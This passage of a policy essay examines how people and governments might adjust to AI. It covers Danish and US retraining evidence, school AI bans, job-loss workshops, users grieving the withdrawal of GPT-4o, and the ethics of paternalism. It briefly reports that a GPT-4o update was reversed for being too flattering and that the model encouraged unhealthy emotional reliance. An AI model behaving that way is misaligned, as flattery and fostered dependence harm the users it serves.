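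After 30 months, access to individual help had raised people's earnings, but adding an offer of money for training had no detectable further effect. Training may still be useful, since many people who were offered the money didn't use it, others found training elsewhere, and 30 months leaves little time for a long course to raise earnings. Still, a government that wants quick results from a limited budget would do better to hire good advisers than to offer training vouchers.

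Denmark does far more than the US to support and retrain people who lose their jobs. Danish employers can dismiss people fairly easily, but those who have joined an unemployment insurance fund can receive up to 90% of their previous pay, though a cap makes the share much lower for high earners. In return, they have to look for work and take part in training or other programmes. Denmark has typically spent well over 1% of its national income on such programmes, compared with about 0.1% in the US.

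Danish training appears to work better. *What Works for the Unemployed?*, by Anders Humlum, Jakob Munch and Mette Rasmussen, compares unemployed people who were assigned almost at random to caseworkers, some of whom sent more people on courses than others. Classroom training raised employment by 25% two years after the job loss, largely by helping people change occupation. The gains were largest for people whose old work was exposed to offshoring, so the results are a reasonable guide for workers whose occupation is shrinking because of AI.

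These findings differ partly because of the research methods. Simple comparisons make Danish training look worse too, because people with poorer prospects are more likely to take it. But Denmark also has a denser system of advisers who can steer people towards suitable courses. American programmes do well when they are similarly selective. Lawrence Katz and colleagues, in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), examined randomised trials of programmes that screened applicants and trained them for particular industries with well-paid vacancies. Earnings rose by 14% to 39% in the year after training, though most participants were low-wage workers rather than people who had lost a long-held career.

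### When many occupations change at once

Almost all of this evidence concerns a small share of the workforce changing jobs while the rest of the economy stayed much the same. A laid-off factory worker could train as a nursing assistant because hospitals were hiring and few other factory workers wanted the job. If AI displaces translators, bookkeepers and programmers in the same few years, they may compete for the same openings.

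A Danish experiment shows how evaluations of job-search programmes can mislead policymakers. From late 2005, two counties randomly assigned about half of newly unemployed people to a programme of early, frequent meetings and compulsory activities. Brian Krogh Graversen and Jan van Ours found that the median participant was unemployed for 11.5 weeks, compared with 14 weeks in the control group. But Pieter Gautier and colleagues, in *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance* (2018), compared these counties with the rest of Denmark and found that the control group had found work more slowly than similar people elsewhere. Some participants had evidently taken jobs that other people would otherwise have got. Gautier and colleagues calculated that extending the programme to everyone would do more harm than good, although an ordinary cost-benefit analysis supported it.

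Training can avoid some of this problem if it teaches skills that are in short supply, because trainees then fill jobs that would otherwise stay empty. AI makes it harder to predict which skills those will be, and the temporary gains that Hyman found might fade sooner.

Eligibility is another difficulty. Trade Adjustment Assistance requires an official finding that foreign competition contributed to the job losses. A similar rule for AI would miss the young people firms don't hire. California's notices have the same gap, since they apply only to mass layoffs and similar events. Insurance that pays out when conditions worsen across an occupation could reach more people, provided it also covered beginners who had never paid into it.

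The wage supplement for older workers looks more promising as a response to AI than its small place in the trade programme suggests. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the eligibility age of 50. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the researchers estimate that the scheme paid for itself. Officials can run such a supplement without guessing which occupations will survive, but it depends on jobs being available, so it would help little if AI caused mass unemployment. In that case, people would have to rely mainly on income support, and the government would need a source of revenue other than wages.

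### Restricting AI in schools

Schools have had to act with much less evidence. Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that in September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Whether these restrictions help students learn is a more immediate question than whether they are paternalistic, since schools already restrict children in many ways.

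A Stanford review found 1,686 papers on AI in schools, of which only 52 could test cause and effect. According to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

In an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let some students practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot and others with a version that gave hints instead of answers (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2025). The ordinary chatbot raised marks during practice by 48%, but when students then took an exam without it, they did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. The version with hints raised practice marks by 127% and largely removed the harm in the exam, but its users did no better in the exam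 than students who had practised without AI.

The Turkish students used GPT-4, a much older model than those now available, and a few practice sessions can't show how years of using AI affect a child's education. But the experiment suggests that schools should be wary of judging AI by the quality of students' homework, since they can produce better work while learning less.

The American bans are what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. They are quick to introduce and fairly easy to reverse, which is useful when the evidence is thin. But they also stop students from using AI in ways that seem to help, and schools can't enforce them at home, where a student who isn't allowed to use an AI tutor in class may still get a chatbot to write the essay. Moving more assessed work into the classroom would address that problem, whether or not the bans continue.

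The restrictions could also produce some of the missing evidence, but a moratorium covering every student leaves no comparison group. A district could instead let randomly chosen schools use an AI tutor, then test all its students without AI at the end of the year. If it published the results before renewing its policy, other districts would have better evidence than New York and Los Angeles had in September.

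## Psychological measures and how well they have worked

Income support and retraining do little for someone who has lost a vocation. Toffler proposed a programme of psychological measures in 1970, and researchers have since tested several similar ones.

### Toffler's remedies

Toffler wanted people to have some control over how much change they took on at once, though he thought trying to stop change would be "moral lunacy". His simplest remedy was the personal stability zone, a part of life that someone deliberately keeps the same while other parts change. He describes a man who had gone through several love affairs, a divorce and a remarriage in a very short time, but had kept the same job for ten years and drove a battered old car. He suggested that a new widow should perhaps not rush to sell her house. People could plan ahead by estimating how much time and emotional energy they give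 to work, marriage, children and so on, and how this might shift over the next ten years.

The Danish engineers who set aside time to code by hand had created what Toffler called a stability zone, though they probably weren't following his advice. There don't seem to be any trials of teaching people to do this. Toffler expected such tactics to work less well as change sped up, because people would lose more by staying put, as when someone who refuses to move to another city may lose their job.

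So he also wanted people to help one another. The psychologist Herbert Gerjuoy had suggested temporary groups for people facing the same change, such as a divorce, a new occupation or retirement. Members would compare plans rather than air grievances, and hear from others who were further along. Antenatal classes and clubs for newcomers to a town already worked this way.

For individual crises, Toffler proposed counsellors chosen mainly because they had recently been through the same thing. In *A Controlled Study of Self-Help Intervention for Widows* (1980), Mary Vachon and colleagues tested this idea with 162 widows. They paired 68 of them with another widow, who offered emotional support and practical help. Over two years both groups recovered in much the same way, but the paired women recovered faster. This is unusually direct evidence that support can speed up adjustment. Such support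 is harder to arrange for AI because few people have yet been through the losses it may cause, although translators who have lost work to it might soon be able to advise accountants facing the same loss.

Toffler took the half-way house as his model for making abrupt changes gradual. Some prisons let inmates work outside by day and return at night, and he wanted to apply the same principle to retirement. Many people now retire gradually, but this may not be what makes them content. Esteban Calvo, Kelly Haverstick and Steven Sass, in *Gradual Retirement, Sense of Control, and Retirees' Happiness* (2009), followed older Americans from full-time work into full retirement. Their happiness depended on whether they felt they had chosen to retire or been forced to, and it made little difference whether they stopped gradually or all at once.

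AI may also make gradual retirement less dependable. Nayak, Gautam and Varanasi (2026), in *Concerns and Strategic Responses of Older Workers Navigating Generative AI*, interviewed 21 professionals in India, with an average age of 57, about "bridge" jobs between a main career and retirement. Generative AI had left them unsure which of their skills would still be in demand, so planning to retire through a bridge job had become risky.

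Toffler's most ambitious proposals were enclaves of the past and of the future. People could escape from change for weeks or even years in an enclave of the past, which would have weekly newspapers and only a few hours of television a day. Society would subsidise these places, partly as insurance in case a new product proved catastrophic for everyone who used it. Amish villages show that a community can restrict technology for generations. But their residents share a religion and usually grew up there, so the villages are poor evidence that a stay would help an exhausted office worker.

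Enclaves of the future would let people rehearse a change. For example, a family might watch films of their new neighbourhood and school before they move. Many employers use a modest version called a realistic job preview, which shows applicants the unpleasant parts of a job as well as the attractive ones. Jean Phillips combined earlier studies in *Effects of Realistic Job Previews on Multiple Organizational Outcomes* (1998) and found that previews reduced staff turnover only slightly.

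Slaughter complains that Toffler left individuals to cope with changes that organisations produce, and this criticism applies to these remedies too. People who blame "technology" for those changes have nobody to challenge. Slaughter also finds nothing in the book about meaninglessness, lack of purpose or spiritual hunger, which he considers at least as serious as the speed of change. He thinks Toffler described the institutions he wanted without explaining how ordinary people, with quite different views of the world, would come to take part in them. School courses about the future spread in the 1970s, but they lacked a solid theory, and many schools dropped them in the 1980s.

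This criticism applies to the stability zone, in which workers arrange their lives around their employers' decisions. It applies less well to the half-way house, because gradual retirement requires employers to change too.

### What 386 experts recommended

Many AI experts share Slaughter's dislike of leaving individuals to cope. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports a survey that Elon University in North Carolina ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. The university invited more than 4,000 people, including AI executives, academics, officials and campaigners. About half came from its earlier studies, and invitees could pass the link on. In all, 386 people answered at least one question and 251 wrote at least a few words of their own.

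About 53% of them expected most people to be very or somewhat resilient in adjusting to AI, while 45% expected most people to be only a little resilient or not resilient at all.

The experts' recommendations covered nearly every part of society. They wanted governments to give people ways to contest decisions made by AI, and developers to build in pauses that make users stop and think. Employers could reserve some work for humans. Schools could teach "existential literacy", meaning an understanding of how technology affects people's goals, values and identities. Some experts also favoured "analog communities" for people who want to avoid AI, which sound much like enclaves of the past.

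According to Anderson and Rainie, most of the experts thought individual "grit" would not be enough. *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change*, from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, quotes several of their reasons. Marc Rotenberg, who directs a centre on AI policy, argues that individuals can't realistically find the errors and biases in complex systems, so they need courts, regulators and ombudsmen to do it. Scott Santens, a campaigner for basic income, expects people to blame themselves for losing jobs when the causes are plainly structural. The Swiss ethicist Evelyne Tauchnitz worries that people who become very good at coping may stop objecting to things they ought to resist.

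These are good arguments, but the survey can't show how widely experts accept them. None of the published questions offered a choice between institutions and grit, so "most" is Anderson and Rainie's reading of the essays. Fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and people who worry about resilience may have been more likely to reply. The essay question was also about strengthening both "human and systems resilience", which encouraged people to write about systems. Above all, experts can only say what they expect to work, and many of them study technology rather than psychological treatment.

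### Workshops for people who have lost their jobs

The best-tested psychological measure for unemployment resembles Gerjuoy's groups. Researchers in Michigan developed a programme called JOBS in the 1980s and tested a revised version, JOBS II, in the 1990s. *Financial strain and depression in the U.S.* describes the revised course, in which 12 to 22 recently unemployed people attended five four-hour sessions in one week, led by a man and a woman. They practised looking for work and learned to expect setbacks and plan for them, so that a rejection would be less likely to make them give up.

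The researchers randomly assigned people to the workshop or to a short booklet of job-seeking tips. *Interventions to reduce the impact of unemployment and economic hardship* reports that two years later, people in the workshop group were more likely to be working and had, on average, very slightly fewer symptoms of depression (a standardised coefficient of −0.06). Among the roughly 40% of participants at high risk of depression, the workshop reduced symptoms by about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to a point where about 58% of the others had worse symptoms. The odds of a probable major depressive episode were also 39% lower in the workshop group as a whole.

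An effect that lasts two years is impressive for a week-long course, but the course may not work equally well everywhere. The same review reports small improvements in depression after six months and two years for a Finnish version, whereas *Interventions to Foster Mental Health and Reintegration in Individuals Who Are Unemployed*, a newer review, lists no significant effect on depression for the main Finnish trial.

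The Michigan workshop seems to have worked partly by getting people into jobs, which eased their money worries and so their depression. This makes it less promising if AI causes a general shortage of work. Even in ordinary times, some participants may have taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to other people, as happened in the Danish job-search experiment.

A related Finnish programme might suit people whose jobs AI is changing rather than ending. In a 2012 trial, Jukka Vuori and colleagues randomly assigned 718 employees of 17 organisations to either workshops on managing their careers or printed information. Seven months later, those assigned to workshops had fewer depressive symptoms and were less inclined to retire early. The differences were small, though again largest for people who had been doing badly at the start. A government with a limited budget should probably offer such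 workshops first to people who already show signs of depression, because most of the others would gain little.

### Learning to recognise manipulation

Psychological inoculation, often called prebunking, can also prepare people for manipulation before they encounter it. It shows them a weak example of a manipulative technique and explains how it works, in the hope that they will recognise the real thing. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues made short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices between two extremes. They ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements and, within a day, gave some viewers a one-question test. Among the more than 22,000 users studied, those who had seen a video recognised the technique about 5% more often than those who had not.

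The benefit of training people to recognize misinformation fades. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2021) had people play either *Bad News*, a game in which players spread misinformation, or Tetris. When tested repeatedly, the *Bad News* players were still better at judging fake headlines three months later. Without repeated tests, the benefit was no longer significant after two months. In 2025 Maertens and colleagues reported five larger experiments with nearly 12,000 people. Texts and videos could remain effective for a month, the game's effect wore off sooner, and reminders helped people remember what they had learned.

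More worryingly, the games may make people suspicious of everything. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that players mostly became more likely to call any headline false, and no better at telling true news from false. This would prepare people poorly for AI, since they will also need to believe genuine recordings and accurate advice. The experiments also used headlines and posts, which are much easier to study than a chatbot that adjusts its arguments to the person it is talking to.

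### Teaching people about AI

AI literacy courses teach what AI systems can do, how they work and where they fail. Their popularity has grown much faster than research on whether they change behaviour. In one experiment, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru gave some final-year school students a text explaining how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it well. The students then solved mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

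Students accepted 52% of the wrong suggestions. The text did not significantly reduce that share, but it did make students ignore more of the correct suggestions. As with the games about misinformation, teaching people to be careful seems to have made them more suspicious without improving their judgment.

Knowing more about AI may make people overconfident. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues asked 246 people to solve logic problems from a law school entrance test with AI's help. Participants did better than people normally do without AI but overestimated their scores, and those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't show what a year of teaching would do. A longer course might work better if students practised spotting AI's mistakes and found out straight away whether they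 were right. Schools should test such courses by giving students a mixture of good and bad AI advice several months later, because a quiz on how chatbots work won't show whether students use them more wisely.

### People attached to an AI model

Sometimes people lose an AI system itself. An early case came in February 2023, when the maker of Replika, an AI companion app, removed erotic role-play and many companions suddenly seemed cold. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes research that found users felt as though their companion had died. The company restored the old behaviour for existing customers the next month. More recently, *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reported research that also found some users grieve when a company updates a companion's personality.

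GPT-4o was the standard model in ChatGPT for 451 days, not a companion app, and people used it for everything from business writing to comfort at night. The main dates come from Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) and OpenAI's notices.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Released GPT-4o |
| April 2025 | Reversed an update that had made it too flattering |
| 7 August 2025 | Replaced it with GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days |
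| September 2025 | Confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during emotional conversations, whichever one the user had chosen |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT in 15 days |
| 13 February 2026 | Withdrew it from ChatGPT, except in some business and education customers' custom chatbots |
| 3 April 2026 | Ended that exception |

Lai studied 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from nine days in August 2025. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% expressed a personal attachment. One user had named the model Rui and felt that GPT-5 was somebody else: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wished for a chance to say goodbye. Some said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety or depression.

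People were also angry at having no choice. Of the posts that described the change with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% made demands about rights or fair treatment, compared with about 15% of the rest. Expressions of grief were no more common in those posts. Only 31 posts used such words, so the figure is uncertain, but it fits the finding that retired people mind being forced out more than stopping suddenly.

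Wu's later collection covers nearly 62,000 posts in 38 languages, up to March 2026. Of the posts with a specific demand, 46% included a call for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% included a call for access to GPT-4o. About 12% included a request for a fairer transition, such as longer notice or a better replacement, and only 1% included a request for compensation or other redress. An AI model sorted the posts, and Wu has not finished checking the results, so small differences between these figures mean little.

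Both collections come from people who cared enough to campaign. The posts in Wu's study came from only 6,270 accounts, about ten posts each. Neither study measured anyone's mental health, so they show that some people were deeply upset, but not how many, for how long, or whether they became ill.

It is also unclear what they lost. Many users called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint and did not find that the newer models had become less empathetic. The loss could still be real, just as a patient can miss a familiar doctor even if the new one is equally kind.

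### How OpenAI handled it, and what a managed withdrawal would involve

OpenAI handled its second withdrawal of GPT-4o better than its first. After the protests in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). When it announced the retirement, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had improved the personality of its newer models and let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. It acknowledged that some people would find the loss frustrating, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

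That percentage understates the problem. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people, and those who didn't pay had lost access to GPT-4o months earlier. Fifteen days is also not much notice. Posts under the hashtag peaked around the withdrawal in February, despite the warning and the new features. OpenAI has since given more notice for some models. Its *Model Release Notes* list 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

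In China, rules meant to prevent emotional dependence on AI seem to have caused sudden losses for people who were already dependent. The rules, which cover human-like AI and took effect on 15 July 2026, forbid companies to encourage emotional dependence and ban virtual partners for children. 虎嗅网 reports that on the same day, at least two large platforms deleted the companions that users had created. One graduate student had learned of this only on 3 July. Her platform let people move selected conversations to another app, but she could not move any because someone else had designed her companion. A woman who ran a hotpot restaurant was discussing dinner with her companion when she received a message saying that it no longer existed.

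A managed withdrawal would start much earlier. When the company released a model, it would say how long it intended to keep it, and it would announce the final date at least several months ahead. It would first close the old model to new users, so that nobody else became attached. Existing users could try the old and new models side by side, and export their conversations and settings in a format other services could read. The company would tell people exactly when their last conversation would be, and direct anyone in serious distress to human help. Lai and Wu both recommend parts of this, including archives and continued access for people who want it.

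Nobody has tested such a plan, and some of it conflicts with safety. OpenAI said GPT-5 reduced the unhealthy emotional reliance it had seen with GPT-4o. If a model is harming some of its users, a long transition prolongs the harm. A model that people will fight to keep is also harder to withdraw, even when there is good reason to. The company could still give most users a long transition while acting faster for those at risk, but it would have to identify those users without humiliating them or reading more of their private conversations than they would accept.

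In October 2026, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) described a proposal from some campaigners that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that people could keep running it themselves. The request had become more urgent because OpenAI was also closing the versions available to software developers. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives January 2027 as the date of that closure.

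If OpenAI published the weights, it would no longer have to run the model for its remaining users, but it could never withdraw the model or correct it if it encouraged someone's delusions. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, without publishing them. This means it could bring a model back later, though that does little for someone who misses it now.

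## The objection from paternalism

To ease the adjustment to AI, some measures limit what adults may do, or try to change how they feel, for their own good. People can object to these measures even if they work, because the right to run one's own life includes the right to make bad choices.

### What counts as paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a precise definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. Someone who does something that affects another person, or leaves something undone, acts paternalistically if all of the following are true:

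- It interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
- The other person has not consented to it.
- The only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the other person's welfare, or in some way promote their interests, values or good.

Dworkin counts lying as interference even without force, along with withholding information that someone has a right to have. People who don't know what is happening to them have not consented, even if they would not have minded. Dworkin asks whether the condition about reasons is too strict, since many laws have several purposes. One way to judge such a law is to ask whether the government would keep it even if it did not benefit the people it restricts. If so, the government has enough reason for the law without paternalism.

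A paternalistic act isn't wrong by definition, and people who accept some paternalism disagree about how much. A man might sign up, in the week after his wife's funeral, for an AI companion that imitates her. Soft paternalists would interfere only to find out whether he is acting voluntarily and knows what he is doing. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, puts the idea slightly differently, saying that paternalism is justifiable only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary. If the man still wants the companion once the shock has passed and he understands how it works, soft paternalists must let him have it, while hard paternalists would sometimes stop him anyway.

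Dworkin also distinguishes interfering with people's means from interfering with their ends. A weak paternalist might steer a translator away from a retraining course that won't lead to the job she wants. A strong paternalist might also overrule her wish to stay in translation on lower pay because he thinks she is wrong to care so much about the work.

### The argument

The objection to managed adjustment has four premises:

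1. Competent adults have authority over how they live with a new technology, including how much they use it and what they do if it changes their work.
2. Managed adjustment interferes with that authority, or shapes how people use it, without their consent.
3. It does so for their own good.
4. Treating competent adults in this way wrongs them unless something outweighs the wrong.

It follows that managed adjustment wrongs people unless something outweighs the wrong. Moral theories differ on what would be enough to outweigh it. On many views inspired by Immanuel Kant, no benefit to the person is enough, because taking away adults' decisions treats them as mere means to their own good. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would accept interference that did more good than harm, although they may count making one's own decisions as a good in itself. Contractualists ask what everyone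 would agree to if well informed and suitably motivated. For example, people who know they neglect future risks might agree to a seat-belt law.

The argument treats managed adjustment as a single thing, but measures differ in whether they interfere with people and for whose sake.

### Four measures

The table applies Dworkin's conditions to four measures that a government or school might take.

| Measure | Does it interfere? | Have the people affected consented? | Is it only for their own good? |
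|---|---|---|---|
| A school ban on AI for children | Yes | No | Mostly |
| A compulsory wait before an adult can use an AI companion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Benefits only for people who retrain | Only if they have a claim to the benefit | Disputed | Often not, since it may also save public money |
| Public messages that try to reduce fear | Only if they mislead people or hide something | No | Depends on the sender's motive |

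A school ban restricts children mainly for the sake of their own learning, so it is largely paternalistic. The objection doesn't apply to it because children aren't competent adults. John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in the *Introductory* chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), but he applied it only to adults and thought children need protection from their own actions. This defense gets weaker as students get older, so it supports New York's ban better than Los Angeles' moratorium, which covers some students who are nearly adults.

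Part of the case for a ban is that it would solve a coordination problem. Parents may all prefer that no child use AI for homework, yet let their own children use it for fear that they will fall behind. A ban gives those parents what they want, so it isn't paternalistic towards them.

The clearest case of paternalism is a law that makes adults wait before they can use an AI companion, for example for three days after signing up. The delay restricts them without their consent and for their own good. The law is still paternalistic if it places the duties on the company. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism, in which a law also restricts people it isn't meant to protect, as when a government protects smokers by stopping firms from making cigarettes.

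A soft paternalist might defend the wait as a way to make sure people really want a companion. But a clear explanation and a few questions would test their understanding better, and the grieving man may need much longer than three days. Some supporters might instead worry that loving a machine is degrading, even for people it makes happy. Interfering for that reason would be moral paternalism, which tries to protect people's moral character and requires a much more controversial view of what a good life is.

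Benefits that go only to people who retrain are harder to classify. Dworkin imagines a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, so the father doesn't seem to have interfered with anyone's liberty. Someone with no right to a benefit is in a similar position when the government attaches a condition to it. But a worker who has paid into an unemployment fund for twenty years does have a claim, and a worker with no other income can hardly refuse the condition. Whether people who accept it have consented is a separate question.

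Whether a retraining condition is paternalistic also depends on the reason for it. Mill considered it tyranny to punish idleness, except when the idle person was living on public support or breaking a contract. A government that requires retraining so that people will need benefits for less time is protecting taxpayers, which isn't paternalistic. But this defence holds only if retraining does shorten people's time on benefits, which the mixed results of American programmes leave in doubt. If officials kept an ineffective requirement because they thought studying was good for people, it would be paternalistic.

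Public messages that try to reduce fear aren't paternalistic if they are accurate and people are free to ignore them. Mill allowed reasoning with people, persuading them and even entreating them for their own good. The messages become paternalistic if officials deceive people to calm them. Dworkin gives the example of a doctor who falsely tells a patient that he doesn't have a fatal disease, to keep him from becoming depressed. The doctor wants to change the patient's mood rather than any particular choice, but the patient still loses the chance to prepare for his death.

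Officials can also mislead people without lying. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (Gigerenzer, 2015) describes letters and pamphlets that encourage women to attend breast cancer screening, often by saying that early detection reduces deaths from the disease by 20%. In absolute terms, deaths fall from about five in 1,000 women to four over ten years. Women in the European Union know less about the benefit of screening than women in Russia, who don't receive this kind of persuasion. Similarly, a government could truthfully announce that 95% of workers will keep their jobs next year without mentioning that most of those who will lose them are translators and bookkeepers.

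### Mill's harm principle and the unsafe bridge

Mill's harm principle allows society to compel adults only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good, he wrote, "is not a sufficient warrant" (*Introductory*). The principle still permits many measures for managing the adjustment to AI. For example, a law against fake recordings of candidates protects voters, and compulsory notice of mass layoffs protects workers.

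But Mill didn't think society should prevent every loss. In *On Liberty*, he points out that anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession does so at other people's expense, and argues that the losers have no right to protection unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. On this view, nobody has wronged a translator who loses work to cheaper AI, even though her loss is real.

Mill still thought governments could regulate trade, because selling things affects other people, and he judged many trade restrictions by whether they worked. He might have rejected slowing the release of AI translation as bad economics. Customers could also complain that it restricted their liberty, but they couldn't call it paternalistic if its purpose was to help translators. By contrast, a government that delayed AI companions to protect their users would restrict buyers for their own good, which Mill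 opposed on principle.

Mill's most famous example is a person about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, someone may seize him and turn him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the danger is uncertain, Mill thought it enough to warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

Mill's bridge example gives little support to a compulsory wait for AI companions. Users can be warned in time, and harm to any particular user is uncertain. Many users also want the attachment that others worry about, whereas the person on the bridge doesn't want to fall. Mill thought the law could require warning labels on poisonous drugs, because no buyer could wish not to know about the danger. The law could similarly require companion apps to tell new users that the company may change or delete their companion.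 But Mill opposed limiting the number of pubs to reduce temptation, because this inconvenienced everyone on account of some people's drinking and treated workers like children. The same objection applies to a compulsory wait for every adult.

### Whether paternalism is unavoidable

Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, argue that paternalism cannot be avoided entirely. A cafeteria director has to put the food in some order, and the order affects what people eat. She could choose the order that makes customers best off, choose at random, or try to make them as obese as possible, and hardly anyone would recommend the last two. Employers similarly have to decide what happens to workers who never fill in a pension form. In one study, automatic enrolment with a right to opt out raised initial participation from 49% to 86%. Thaler and Sunstein call such steering "libertarian"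 because people remain free to choose otherwise.

AI involves many such defaults. A companion app either suggests a break after two hours or it doesn't, and an employer's new software comes with its AI assistant switched on or off. A default that people can easily change may not interfere with their liberty or autonomy. Thaler and Sunstein still call it paternalistic, because they apply the word to any policy meant to influence people's choices for their benefit. Dworkin remarks that "benevolence" would describe this just as well. The cafeteria example shows that some influence is unavoidable, but it can't justify a three-day wait that nobody can skip.

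In *Why incoherent preferences do not justify paternalism* (2008), the economist Robert Sugden disputes the idea that people's inconsistent preferences make paternalism inevitable. He argues that markets work on a non-paternalistic principle of mutual advantage. A shop can offer people things they are willing to buy without deciding what is good for them.

Thaler and Sunstein later said that nudges, their name for these mild forms of steering, should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden (2017), in *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, replies that this standard sometimes doesn't settle which way to steer people. A patient may want an operation when his doctor stresses the benefits and refuse it when she stresses the risks, so she can't use his judgement to decide which to stress. Similarly, someone might see an AI companion as a friend in the evening and as a waste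 of time the next morning. A designer who acts on the morning view is substituting his own judgement for the user's.

Sugden accepts the standard for people who admit that they have trouble with self-control. He suggests estimating how common they are from the use of tools such as the "panic button" that lets online gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, the button led to about 3,000 locked accounts a week, or only about one user in 900, although the yearly total could be much larger. A similar lock on AI companions would help people who want help without restricting anyone else.

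Gigerenzer, a psychologist, disputes the evidence that people reason too badly to manage without steering. A review of 40 studies found that people were more likely to agree to surgery when told survival rates rather than death rates. But most of these choices were hypothetical, and the review found no such effect for real decisions, or for medication and immunisation. Gigerenzer would rather teach people to understand risk, which he says even children can learn with suitable numbers or pictures. Teaching people about AI has had less encouraging results so far. A short text failed to help students spot ChatGPT's mistakes, though this was a weak test of education.

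### Companies that already shape choices

Companies would influence people's choices about AI even if governments did nothing. Salesmen and retailers nudge people all the time for their own benefit, as The New York Review of Books points out. An AI company that makes money from long conversations has a reason to make them hard to end. Mill saw the same problem with sellers of alcohol, and thought their interest in encouraging drunkenness justified restrictions that would otherwise violate liberty.

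This is a good argument for regulating how companies influence their users. A rule against encouraging emotional dependence restricts the company and can leave users with more control over their own lives. It is a much weaker argument for taking the product away. When Chinese platforms deleted people's companions, users lost something they had chosen.

Companies can be paternalistic too. If OpenAI let ChatGPT switch models during emotional conversations solely to protect users, it acted paternalistically towards those who hadn't agreed to the switch. Gigerenzer warns that people who design choices for others may make the same mistakes as everyone else and may have conflicts of interest. His warning applies to both companies and governments, so a company's manipulation doesn't entitle a government to manipulate people in the other direction.

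### Holding back information to prevent panic

Suppose a government learns that AI will probably replace most of the country's bookkeepers within two years, and officials want to delay the news to prevent panic. If they only want to spare the bookkeepers distress, the delay is paternalistic, because it withholds information that people arguably have a right to. If they fear that panicking people would harm others, the delay isn't paternalistic, but its justification depends on a factual claim about how people behave.

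Disaster research gives that claim little support. Quarantelli (2001) reports in *The Sociology of Panic* that panic is rare, usually involves only a handful of people and doesn't last long. The best-known apparent exception is an American radio play about an invasion from Mars. Only 12% of the audience even remotely believed it was news, and the stories of people fleeing came from sensational newspaper reports. A Swedish station later broadcast a fictitious news programme about a nuclear accident. Other media reported widespread panic within an hour, but a systematic survey found that fewer than 10% of the audience had believed the programme at all, fewer than 1% had done anything in response, and nobody had fled.

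People often behave well even in real danger. Quarantelli describes research on a nightclub fire that killed 160 people and a stampede at a rock concert that killed 11, in which cooperation was more common than selfishness. Contexts (2002) reports that there was little chaos in German and Japanese cities under bombing, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* reports that panic usually requires several conditions at once: people believe they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the escape routes seem to be closing, flight looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. A forecast about bookkeeping jobs might create the last of these conditions, but it doesn't create the others.

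Officials' fear of disorder can itself be dangerous. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the sociologist Kathleen Tierney and her colleagues investigated reports of panic and mayhem and concluded that they were "disaster myths", according to Scientific American. The people others called looters were taking food for their families and neighbours when shops couldn't process payments and no rescuers were in sight. In *Metaphors Matter* (2006), Tierney, Christine Bevc and Erica Kuligowski describe how the governor of Louisiana and the mayor of New Orleans suspended lifesaving work three days after the storm so that emergency workers could deal with looters. Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argue in *Elites and Panic* (2008) that leaders may fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves.

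The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident is closer to the case of the bookkeepers, because the Japanese government at first withheld computer forecasts of where radioactive material from the plant would drift. Norimitsu Onishi and Martin Fackler reported in the New York Times that people from the town of Namie spent several nights in a district in the path of the material. An adviser to the prime minister said that officials had been afraid of causing panic, though officials also gave other explanations.

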